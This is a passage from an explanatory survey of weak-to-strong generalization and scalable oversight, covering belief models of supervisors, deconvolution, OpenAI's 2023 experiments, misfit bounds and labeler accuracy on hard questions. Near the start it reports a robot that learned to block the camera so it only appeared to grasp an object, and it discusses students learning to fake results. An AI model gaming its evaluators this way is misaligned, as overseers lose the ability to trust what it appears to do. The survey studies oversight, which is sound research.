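The supervisor who thinks that any series with shrinking terms has a finite sum is trying to give correct answers, but this false belief makes the labels wrong. A developer who knew about the belief could account for it when interpreting the labels. Some models of concept shift similarly assume that the supervisor's values or intentions are sound and that false beliefs or limited ability distort the labels.

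OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. A program inferred from these choices what people wanted, and the robot was trained until it did well by that standard. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

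*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a remedy for cases where the developer can't give people a better view. If the developer knows that the people who approved a clip believed the robot was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they want the robot to hold it. The developer can then reward real grasps, even though the approved clip didn't contain one.

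### Labels as beliefs times values

In this model, the supervisor judges a behavior x by its features, such as "the robot holds the ball". Let a_i(x) be how strongly feature i is actually present, b_i(x) how strongly the supervisor believes it is present, and v_i how much the supervisor values it. Then the true rule and the supervisor's rule are

f(x) = Σ a_i(x) v_i and g(x) = Σ b_i(x) v_i.

The same values appear in both rules, so f and g differ only where the supervisor's beliefs differ from the facts. This allows the supervisor to be wrong every time, which the same-side condition of the posterior drift model does not.

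Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the features, the facts a_i and the beliefs b_i, and has the supervisor's numerical ratings of some behaviors. Only the values v_i are unknown, and each rating gives one linear equation for them.

The equations may have more than one solution. Two sets of values fit the ratings equally well if their difference w satisfies Σ b_i(x) w_i = 0 for every rated behavior. The ambiguity consists of the changes Σ a_i(x) w_i that such differences make to the true rule f. A belief model is complete if there is no ambiguity, meaning that any change in values that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves f the same.

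Completeness holds if the actual features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of the believed features of rated behaviors. If a(x) = Σ c_j b(x_j), then f(x) = Σ c_j g(x_j), so the developer can calculate the true value of x from the ratings. This condition is also necessary if the supervisor could have any values.

### The ball and the cup

Suppose there are two features: the robot grasps the ball, and the robot knocks over a cup. A supervisor rates two clips.

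| Clip | What happens | What the supervisor believes | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No grasp, cup stands | Grasp, cup stands | 3 | 0 |
| B | Grasp, cup falls | Grasp, cup falls | 1 | 1 |

The ratings give v₁ = 3 and v₁ + v₂ = 1, so a grasp is worth 3 and a fallen cup is worth −2. Clip B is better than clip A by the supervisor's own values, even though the supervisor rated A higher. A student trained directly on the ratings would learn to fake the grasp. A developer who uses the belief model finds that the fake is worth 0 and a clean grasp is worth 3.

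If the camera doesn't show the cup and the supervisor assumes that it always stays upright, both clips get a rating of 3. These ratings again give v₁ = 3 but don't determine v₂. Clip B could be worth 1, or 13 if the supervisor likes fallen cups. More clips from the same camera would not help, because v₂ never affects a rating.

The developer needs at least one clip in which the supervisor believes the cup has fallen. This belief may be false, as long as the developer knows about it. Completeness therefore requires that the supervisor sometimes believes each relevant problem is present, but not that the supervisor understands every behavior.

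Lang and Forré give a similar example with software. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The ratings are equally consistent with the evaluator's real values and with values that reward vulnerabilities. Rating a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the earlier one. Prior knowledge can replace a rating. In an example about children's stories with four features, the developer normally needs four ratings, but three are enough if the developer knows that the child's value for scariness is the exact opposite of the value for moral lessons.

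The two training set-ups are special cases of this model. When the developer uses only easy problems, the supervisor's beliefs are correct on everything rated. The values carry over to hard problems if the features of the hard problems are weighted sums of the features of the easy ones, but the ratings provide no information about a feature that never occurs in easy problems. A developer who trains on labels for hard problems as if they were correct in effect assumes that the supervisor's beliefs are always true. The student then learns g, unless something else in its training steers it toward f.

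Belief models are less useful for factual questions. In the infinite series example, the developer already knows that the supervisor wants the correct answer. A developer who knows the supervisor's false belief can see that the 100 "yes" labels shouldn't be trusted, but not which 40 are right. The facts a_i have to come from another source, such as a student that knows more than the supervisor.

### Covering models

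Nobody can write down a person's concepts and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré consider larger models that "cover" the supervisor's true belief model. A larger model covers the true one if, for any values the supervisor might have, some set of values in the larger model gives the same ratings and the same true rule.

For example, the developer's model might distinguish firm grasps from loose ones, while the supervisor thinks only of grasps. The developer's model can still represent the supervisor's values by giving both kinds of grasp the same weight. But it has three unknown weights instead of the true model's two, so two ratings are no longer enough. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

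If a covering model is complete, any values in it that reproduce the ratings also give the correct f. A covering model contains by definition a set of values that gives both the ratings and the correct f. Any other set that reproduces the ratings must give the same f, because in a complete model, a change in values that doesn't affect the ratings doesn't affect f either.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator looks from below and sees which column each is in, but not which row. If the developer's model gives pressing a separate value in each arrangement, the model could reward pressing when the hand is beside the button in the top row and penalize it by the same amount when they are side by side in the bottom row. The evaluator considers both rows equally likely, so the two values cancel in every rating and the ambiguity remains. The ambiguity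 disappears if the developer assumes that pressing has the same value in rotated and mirrored arrangements.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data. One copy of the model processes the full behavior, and its internal activations represent the facts. A second copy's activations represent the supervisor's beliefs. The developer fits a weighted sum of the second copy's activations to the supervisor's ratings, then applies the same weights to the first copy's activations.

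This works only if a single linear translation turns the first copy's activations into the features the supervisor cares about and the second copy's into the features the supervisor believes are present. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in a model's activations, which makes the first half of this condition plausible. The second half is more doubtful, because the second copy must miss what the supervisor misses. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to achieve this:

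- If the supervisor only lacks information, give the second copy the same limited view.
- Instruct or fine-tune the second copy to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Use an earlier version from the same training run, which may have similar blind spots.

An instruction to think like a person could change the model's answers while its activations still represent the truth. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They report no experiments, and nobody appears to have tested the proposal since.

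### Teaching a model to talk like a pirate

Somerstep and colleagues assume that the student can already do the task and has to find out which task the supervisor has in mind. They don't require a description of the supervisor's beliefs. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, the task is to answer questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answers in the pirate style the developer wants, but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

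The style is an example of the hidden concept, K, in their model. The strong model's answers are a mixture over concepts:

P(y | x) = Σ_k P(k | x) P(y | x, k).

In the target task, only the proportions P(k | x) change, so the proportion of pirate answers should rise to 100 percent. The developer sees the strong model's ordinary answers and the weak model's answers to the target questions, but never sees a correct answer in the target style or the concept behind any answer. The weak model's bias can also differ between the two settings.

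A numerical example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0 under concept A and 10 under concept B. The strong model uses each concept half the time, so its average answer is 5. The developer wants it to use concept B. The weak model uses B, but with a bias, so its answers average 8.

Training on the weak labels pulls the strong model from 5 toward 8. More labels only determine the 8 more precisely. In the linear version of the model, let w be the weight that training gives to the weak labels and 1 − w the weight it gives to the strong model's original rule. The expected squared error is then at least

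w² × (weak model's bias)² + (1 − w)² × (strong model's original bias)²,

plus a term that is never negative. If both biases equal 1, the error is at least 1/2 for every w, however many labels there are. If the weak labels are noisy but unbiased, training on them alone does approach the correct rule, as on the medium questions.

In label refinement, the strong model relies on in-context learning to infer the concept from the weak labels in its prompt. Since 8 is closer to 10 than to 0, the strong model will mostly infer concept B. If it does so with probability 0.95, the new labels average 9.5. These labels no longer contain the weak model's bias within concept B, but 5 percent of them follow the wrong concept. A student that trains on more of them gets closer to 9.5, not to 10.

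The two papers differ on how serious this error is. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that the error from wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as more examples are added to the prompt. The rate depends on the square of the overlap between the weak model's rule and the correct one, so a weak model with an overlap of 0.3 needs nine times as many examples as one with 0.9. But the proof assumes that the concepts are unrelated to each other and that the weak model's bias never resembles a wrong concept. In the more general model of Somerstep and colleagues, the bias can make the right concept look unlikely. Even without this problem, any fixed number of examples leaves some error.

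Their alternative separates the concepts before combining them again, a process they call deconvolution:

1. From the strong model's ordinary data, estimate how it answers under each concept.
2. From the weak labels, estimate how often each concept occurs in the target task.
3. Match each concept in the weak labels to the most similar one in the ordinary data.
4. Combine the strong model's answers for each concept with the proportions from the weak labels.

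In the numerical example, the weak labels cluster around 8. The procedure matches this cluster to concept B and returns 10, the correct answer the strong model already has for that concept. The weak labels determine only which concept to use, so their bias doesn't carry over into the answer.

The estimates approach the correct rule as data accumulate, but only under strong assumptions. The developer must know the mathematical form of the answers within each concept, and different mixtures of concepts must produce different data. The weak model's version of each concept must also be closer to the strong model's version of that concept than to its version of any other. Suppose the strong model's answers are 0 for concept A and 10 for concept B, and B is correct. If the weak answers averaged 4 and the developer compared them directly with the strong model's, the procedure would choose A and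 return 0, which is worse than the supervisor's own answer. Learning can also be slow. In one regression case in the paper, halving the error takes about 256 times as much data.

The infinite series example would probably violate the matching assumption. If the student has read enough homework containing the supervisor's mistake, it might be able to use both "does the series have a finite sum?" and "do its terms shrink toward zero?" as concepts, and the supervisor's labels fit the second one perfectly.

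### Experiments with style and mathematics

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* tests refinement with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as strong models. Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model gave the weak labels in the pirate task. GPT-4o graded the answers to two sets of 100 questions from 1 to 10 for content and style. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average scores across the four weak models.

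| Training method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak labels, through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

In the second method, the weak models trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. This transferred the style along with many of the mistakes. Mixing in the strong model's own answers preserved the content but lost much of the style. Refinement balanced style and content best, although its style scores on AlpacaEval were lower than the second method's.

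The results in mathematics were more mixed. Three weak models were fine-tuned on correct solutions and then labeled problems from GSM8K and MATH. Training on these labels did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo and often made it much less accurate, while training on refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels. In a later test on GSM8K by Somerstep and colleagues, refined labels helped GPT-3.5-Turbo less than solutions written by the more capable GPT-4o did.

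Somerstep and colleagues tested a simplified version of deconvolution only on the pirate task. They sorted the strong model's answers into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the weak labels and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The model learned the style without losing accuracy, whereas refinement transferred the style incompletely. This test is favorable because pirate style is visible in almost every sentence and has nothing to do with whether the answer is true, so it is easy to separate the supervisor's intention from its mistakes. When a supervisor applies a false rule in mathematics, the labels contain no such feature to distinguish the two.

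### Mistakes and preferences

Suppose a supervisor gives a rating of 3 to a clip in which the robot grasps the ball and knocks over the cup. The supervisor may dislike fallen cups but not have noticed this one, or may have noticed it and not minded. The rating is the same in both cases, so a developer with the wrong model of the supervisor's beliefs will infer the wrong values.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. So observing the behavior can't rule out any reward function, even if the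 observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under some reward function.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Such a program can also compute the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

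- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it. They do prove, under mild assumptions about the programming language, that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same length. The mirror image reverses everything the person wants and has the planner reverse it back. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

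The same reversal is possible in the model of Lang and Forré if the developer doesn't know the supervisor's beliefs. Changing the sign of every b_i and every v_i leaves all the ratings unchanged but reverses f. Their method avoids this because it assumes the beliefs are known. The deconvolution procedure likewise assumes that the weak labels resemble the intended concept more than any other concept.

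Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of reply. They call such additions "normative assumptions" and hope that a few, together with enough data, will be sufficient. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But a poor assumption can do harm. For example, a method that makes the common assumption that people's mistakes are random will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

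For factual questions, the developer can reasonably assume that the supervisor wants to give the correct answer. But the developer can't tell from the labels alone which of the supervisor's beliefs are false, and so needs other evidence, such as anchors or how the labels change when the supervisor can see more. For example, if people rate the robot lower once white lines show its depth, they probably wanted a real grasp all along. This inference assumes that people judge better when they see more, which few would dispute. But if no person can follow a proof, the developer may have no way to give the supervisor a better view of it.

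## The view that strong students do not copy all of their supervisor's errors

Even if nobody can describe or correct the supervisor's false beliefs, the developer can still train the student on the faulty labels and hope that it doesn't learn the errors. On this view there is concept shift, but the student may find the correct labeling rule f easier to learn than the supervisor's rule g. Suppose a supervisor misjudges some proofs for largely unrelated reasons. A student that already knows mathematics can fit most of the grades by judging whether each proof is valid. To fit the rest, it would need a separate explanation for each mistake.

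Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They describe their main set-up as closer to concept shift and noisy labels, and training on correctly labeled easy problems as "a classic covariate shift problem". They also fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, which improved average accuracy but not accuracy on hard puzzles.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2023

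Burns and colleagues used models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Small models supervised larger ones, and a second copy of each student trained on correct labels, to show what it could achieve. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after correct training − supervisor's accuracy).

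In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 56.6 percent of test images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between those two baselines, a PGR of about 42 percent. A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 100 percent means that it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels.

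The main experiments covered three kinds of task. On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, about ethics, common sense and other subjects, PGR was above 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were similar in size. The third task, reward modeling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots. The model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer, and PGR was usually about 10 percent.

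Performance gap recovered (PGR) can be positive even when training made the student less accurate, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the student's own earlier accuracy. In chess, some student models with much weaker supervisors found the best move less often after fine-tuning than before.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make students rely more on what they already knew. Their confidence loss is

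(1 − α) × CE(student's answer, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's answer, student's answer rounded to yes or no).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target answer. The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the student trains toward 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so it can keep answering "yes". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

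The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. One would expect this, because the loss reinforces a student's existing predictions, and those of smaller students are more often wrong.

### Copying during training

Without the confidence loss, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, even before they had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment, which could only be found with correct labels, would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 points in reward modeling.

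Burns and colleagues say that a student with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would make PGR zero. This assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's rule and that the supervisor's errors are a fixed function of the problem, unlike the independent errors on medium questions in the earlier example.

The students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did on problems it got wrong, although they had more capacity to learn its errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit another model's mistakes from limited data.

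Training on a weak supervisor's faulty labels can also make correct answers easier to extract from a model's activations. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original models' activations averaged 72 percent accuracy. After the models had trained on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for full fine-tuning on correct labels. A developer with some correct labels might therefore recover answers that the student's own output gets wrong.

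### Errors that are easy, hard or impossible to imitate

If students outperform their supervisors because the supervisors' errors are hard to fit, making those errors easier to fit should remove the advantage. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its rule exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When random errors replaced the supervisor's errors at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

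They then added random mistakes to the labels of one of these supervisors, so that the labels contained both kinds of error. The student's accuracy came close to what the supervisor's had been before the random mistakes were added. The student had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as a student would with the medium and hard questions in the earlier example.

In other tests, wrong labels were equally common but fell on different questions, such as the longest ones or those on which a well-trained model was least sure. PGR varied widely depending on which questions had the wrong labels. Students picked up the errors much faster when all the wrong labels were on the longest questions.

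The most extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to the question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate the supervisor by repeating the opinion. Compared with the original questions, average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary training, and from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence loss.

These tests matter because people's errors may be easier for a student to imitate than a small model's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Burns and colleagues list this as a main difference between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman systems. Another main difference is that the pretraining text probably contained material similar to the test questions, which makes the relevant knowledge easier to draw out.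 The image experiment avoids this second difference because the student's features came from a network that had learned from images without labels.

### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show when a student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. They distinguish between correcting the supervisor's wrong labels and extending to problems the supervisor left unlabeled.

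Supporters of this view give the example of a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if the word "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else, but one that represents the meaning of whole texts will have more difficulty making its answer depend on a single word.

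In the theory, each problem has neighbors, such as paraphrases of a review. A student is robust at a problem if it gives all the neighbors the same answer. Take the labeled problems that share one correct answer, and let α now be the proportion that the supervisor gets wrong, which must be below one half. Expansion with constant c means that for every sufficiently large set U of correctly labeled problems,

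share of wrongly labeled problems with a neighbor in U > c × (U's share of the correctly labeled problems).

Only sets that correspond to rules the student could learn have to satisfy this.

Suppose the supervisor labels 100 positive reviews, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and expansion holds with c = 0.8. A robust student that disagrees with 18 of the labels is right on at least 60 of the 80 correctly labeled reviews, or three quarters. Expansion then implies that more than 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of the wrongly labeled reviews have neighbors among these correctly labeled ones. Because the student gives neighbors the same answer, it corrects at least 12 of the 20 wrong labels. That leaves at most 8 old mistakes and, among the 18 disagreements, at most 6 new ones. The student's error is therefore at most 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for the supervisor. The triangle inequality alone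 would only guarantee an error of at most 38 percent.

For a student that is robust everywhere, the general bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2),

as long as the disagreement is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which is 32 percent in the example. If the student is not robust on some problems, the bound adds their share multiplied by 2α/(1 − 2α).

Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound for unlabeled problems, if these have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones:

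student's error ≤ (disagreement − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

With the same numbers, this is about 4 percent. The bound can't fall below the minimum size of the sets to which expansion applies. The argument works because a robust student that makes a mistake on an unlabeled review makes the same mistake on its labeled neighbors, most of which have correct labels. The labeled and unlabeled problems don't have to overlap, so in principle the bound could apply to a student that learns from easy problems and is tested on hard ones. But the hard problems would need easy neighbors with the same answer, and a forty-page proof probably has no such neighbor among school exercises.

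To test the theory, Lang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on film reviews, using features from a language model. They used paraphrases as neighbors and estimated c with a search that may miss the worst set. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five runs.

| Labeled reviews | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
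| Negative | 0.85 | 11 percent | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 percent | 37 percent | 35 percent |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made slightly more errors than its supervisor on positive ones. On unlabeled reviews, it misclassified 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones, much better than guessing.

### Misfit and gain

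Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which every disagreement between student and supervisor is an improvement on balance. They consider numerical answers and measure error by the average squared difference from the true value. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. Their theorem is

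student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The argument requires three assumptions: the student can represent the true rule, it finds the learnable rule closest to the supervisor's labels, and the set of learnable rules is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable rules is also learnable.

For example, suppose two equally common problems each have a true value of 10, and the student can only learn rules that give both the same value. The supervisor labels them 13 and 9, so the student's closest fit is 11 for both. The supervisor's error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, the misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1.

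The proof treats each rule as a point, with g outside the convex set and f inside it. The student's rule is the point of the set nearest to g. At that point, the directions to g and to f form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from g to f is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's rule to g and to f. If the student's rules form a linear space, as in the example, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit.

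The supervisor's errors in the example, +3 and −1, consist of a shared error of +1 and opposite errors of +2 and −2. The student copies the shared error, which it can represent, and drops the opposite ones. If the labels had been 13 and 13, the misfit would have been zero and the student would have copied the whole error. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that any linear student, meaning one that learns the closest rule in a linear space, copies in full the errors it can represent and drops the rest. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

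The convexity assumption holds when a developer trains only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not when training changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also drops the convexity assumption by using averages of several students, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

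In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor closely matched the misfit, or disagreement, between them. But in synthetic tests where the supervisor had the better internal representation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. A developer can therefore treat disagreement as a gain only if they already know that the student is the better model. Li and Cai show that, in general, no amount of unlabeled data can settle which model is better. In one of their examples, the same labels and the same student are consistent with two possible truths, and the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other.

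For real networks, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the main features that the supervisor and the student learned in pretraining. The student copies errors that involve features it has and the supervisor lacks. Other errors need not affect its answers to new problems, even if it fits every wrong training label exactly. In Lang and colleagues' account, by contrast, the student improves only because it fails to fit some wrong labels. Xue and colleagues turned their theory into a measure that needs no correct labels, and it predicted trends in the results of 150 small models and 52 language models.

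### Limited time, limited labels and a good start

A very able student can represent almost any rule, including its supervisor's, so its own limits may not keep it from copying the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* raises the related objection that the theories of misfit and expansion typically don't guarantee that practical training will produce the improved student. More recent work studies the training process.

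Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which the student is much wider than the supervisor. If training continues to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor's answers, including the errors. If training stops earlier, the student may have learned the true pattern but few of the errors, which lie mostly in features it learns more slowly. Even then, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero has error 1, so a supervisor with error 0.1 can at best produce a student with error 0.01.

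The number of labels can have the same effect as training time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze linear regression with a student no more capable than its supervisor and no early stopping. In many cases, the student outperforms its supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little of the true rule, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's noise. The paper also cites a large study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the gain. Under Cai and Wei's posterior drift model, by contrast, more labels always help, because the supervisor is more likely to be right than wrong on every problem.

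Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what the student must know at the start. In their model, a single direction in the space of problems determines the correct answer, and pretraining gives the student a direction close to it. The weak labels can then improve the student, provided the supervisor's bias φ satisfies

φ ≤ μ √((1 − τ)/2).

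Here φ bounds the difference between the average training steps with weak and correct labels, and μ measures how strongly correct labels pull the student toward the true rule. The number τ, between 0 and 1, marks the edge of the region around the true rule where this pull is reliable. If the bias from weak labels is too large, it could push the student out of this region.

Even within the limit, the bias φ adds 2φ²/μ² to the bound on the student's final squared distance from the true rule, and more labels don't remove this term. With τ = 0.9 and μ = 1, the largest permitted bias is about 0.22. A bias of 0.2 adds 0.08 to the bound, compared with a squared distance of 0.2 at the edge of the region. In simulations, students with a good start quickly became more accurate than their supervisors, but with very long training their errors slowly rose back toward their supervisors'.

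Yao and colleagues also tested 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from successive stages of pretraining. They trained these versions on labels from models with about one billion parameters, which judged whether one response was more helpful or harmless than another. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did, and their accuracy then leveled off. This supports the idea that knowledge from pretraining lets a student outperform its supervisor, at least for judgments that are common in human text.

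### One misconception that is easy to learn

The infinite series questions severely test this view because the supervisor's false belief about shrinking terms is a simple rule that an able student can easily represent.

The expansion bound doesn't apply because the supervisor mislabels every hard question whose correct answer is "no". This makes α equal to 1 and leaves none of those questions with a correct label from which a correction could spread. A student that adopts the false belief fits the labels perfectly, so its misfit is zero, and so is the gain that the misfit theorem guarantees. *Trust Functions* similarly concludes from recent theory that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

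The confidence loss could help, but only if the student already favors the correct answer. Suppose the supervisor wrongly answers "yes" for the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. With α = 0.75, the student trains toward 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 and keeps the correct answer. If it starts at 0.6, which rounds to "yes", it trains toward 1, and the confidence loss reinforces the mistake. A method in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, has the same limitation.

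A language model that has read calculus textbooks would probably start with the correct answer here, and a short training run might not change it. This is the best case for the view, because the student needs the labels only to learn which question to answer. On a research problem that no textbook covers, the student may have the necessary knowledge but be less inclined to use it, while it has already seen the supervisor's way of judging proofs in millions of pages of human writing.

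The finding that larger students copy fewer errors is only limited reassurance, because those errors came from small language models and were probably scattered and hard to predict. An able student could correct many of people's mistakes on hard problems if those are also scattered, but if people share a few simple misconceptions, a more able student may learn them faster. To find out which is more common, researchers have to ask people to label hard problems whose answers are already known.

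## How labeling accuracy falls as problems get harder

When researchers know the answers to a set of problems, they can have people or models label the problems and plot the labelers' accuracy against difficulty. On yes/no questions, the curve can take three shapes, and each supports a different view of supervision.

| What happens on hard yes/no questions | Repeated labels for one question | View it supports |
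|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls toward 50 percent | Split, with a small majority for the correct answer | Posterior drift, where enough labels reveal the correct answer |
| Accuracy falls below 50 percent | Often the same wrong answer | Concept shift with systematic errors, where the developer needs anchors, a model of the supervisor's beliefs or a student that resists the errors |
| The supervisor abstains | Few or none | Covariate shift, where the student learns from easy labels alone |

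The developer needs more labels as accuracy approaches 50 percent. Moving the majority two standard errors away from an even split takes about 100 independent labels at 60 percent accuracy and 10,000 at 51 percent. At exactly 50 percent, the labels carry no information. Cai and Wei's model excludes this case for questions that an expert always gets right, because it requires the supervisor's accuracy on them to stay above a fixed minimum.

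Average accuracy doesn't show whether supervisors err independently or share a misconception. If they are 60 percent accurate on hard questions, a majority vote over many labels could get nearly every question right when their errors are independent, but could still get 40 percent wrong when they make the same mistakes.

### Experts and non-experts

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent excluding questions where they later identified mistakes. Skilled non-experts got 34 percent right, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely.

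Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53 percent of the answers and the non-experts about 12 percent. But the non-experts could have the same average if they knew more of the answers and shared misconceptions that pushed their accuracy on the rest below 25 percent.

The best-known part of the test, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection largely determines those people's scores, so Diamond can't show how accurate people are on hard questions in general. Diamond is fairly easy for current models, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45 percent.

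Groups of specialists can be reliable on difficult questions. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked eight chemists 600 questions about which part of a molecule best explains an observed effect. Before seeing the paper behind each question, at least five of the eight chose the paper's answer on 94 percent of the questions, so a majority vote would work well here. On the other 6 percent, the chemists may have shared a mistake, or the answer key may have been wrong. An AI judge had already removed ambiguous questions, which probably increased the agreement.

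Specialists did much worse at checking long reports written by AI. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check reports on research questions the specialists had proposed from their own fields. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. Of these 143 claims, 120 were sentences the researchers had changed to introduce an error, and 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. They also reported high confidence, and people who don't notice where they are unreliable are unlikely to abstain there.

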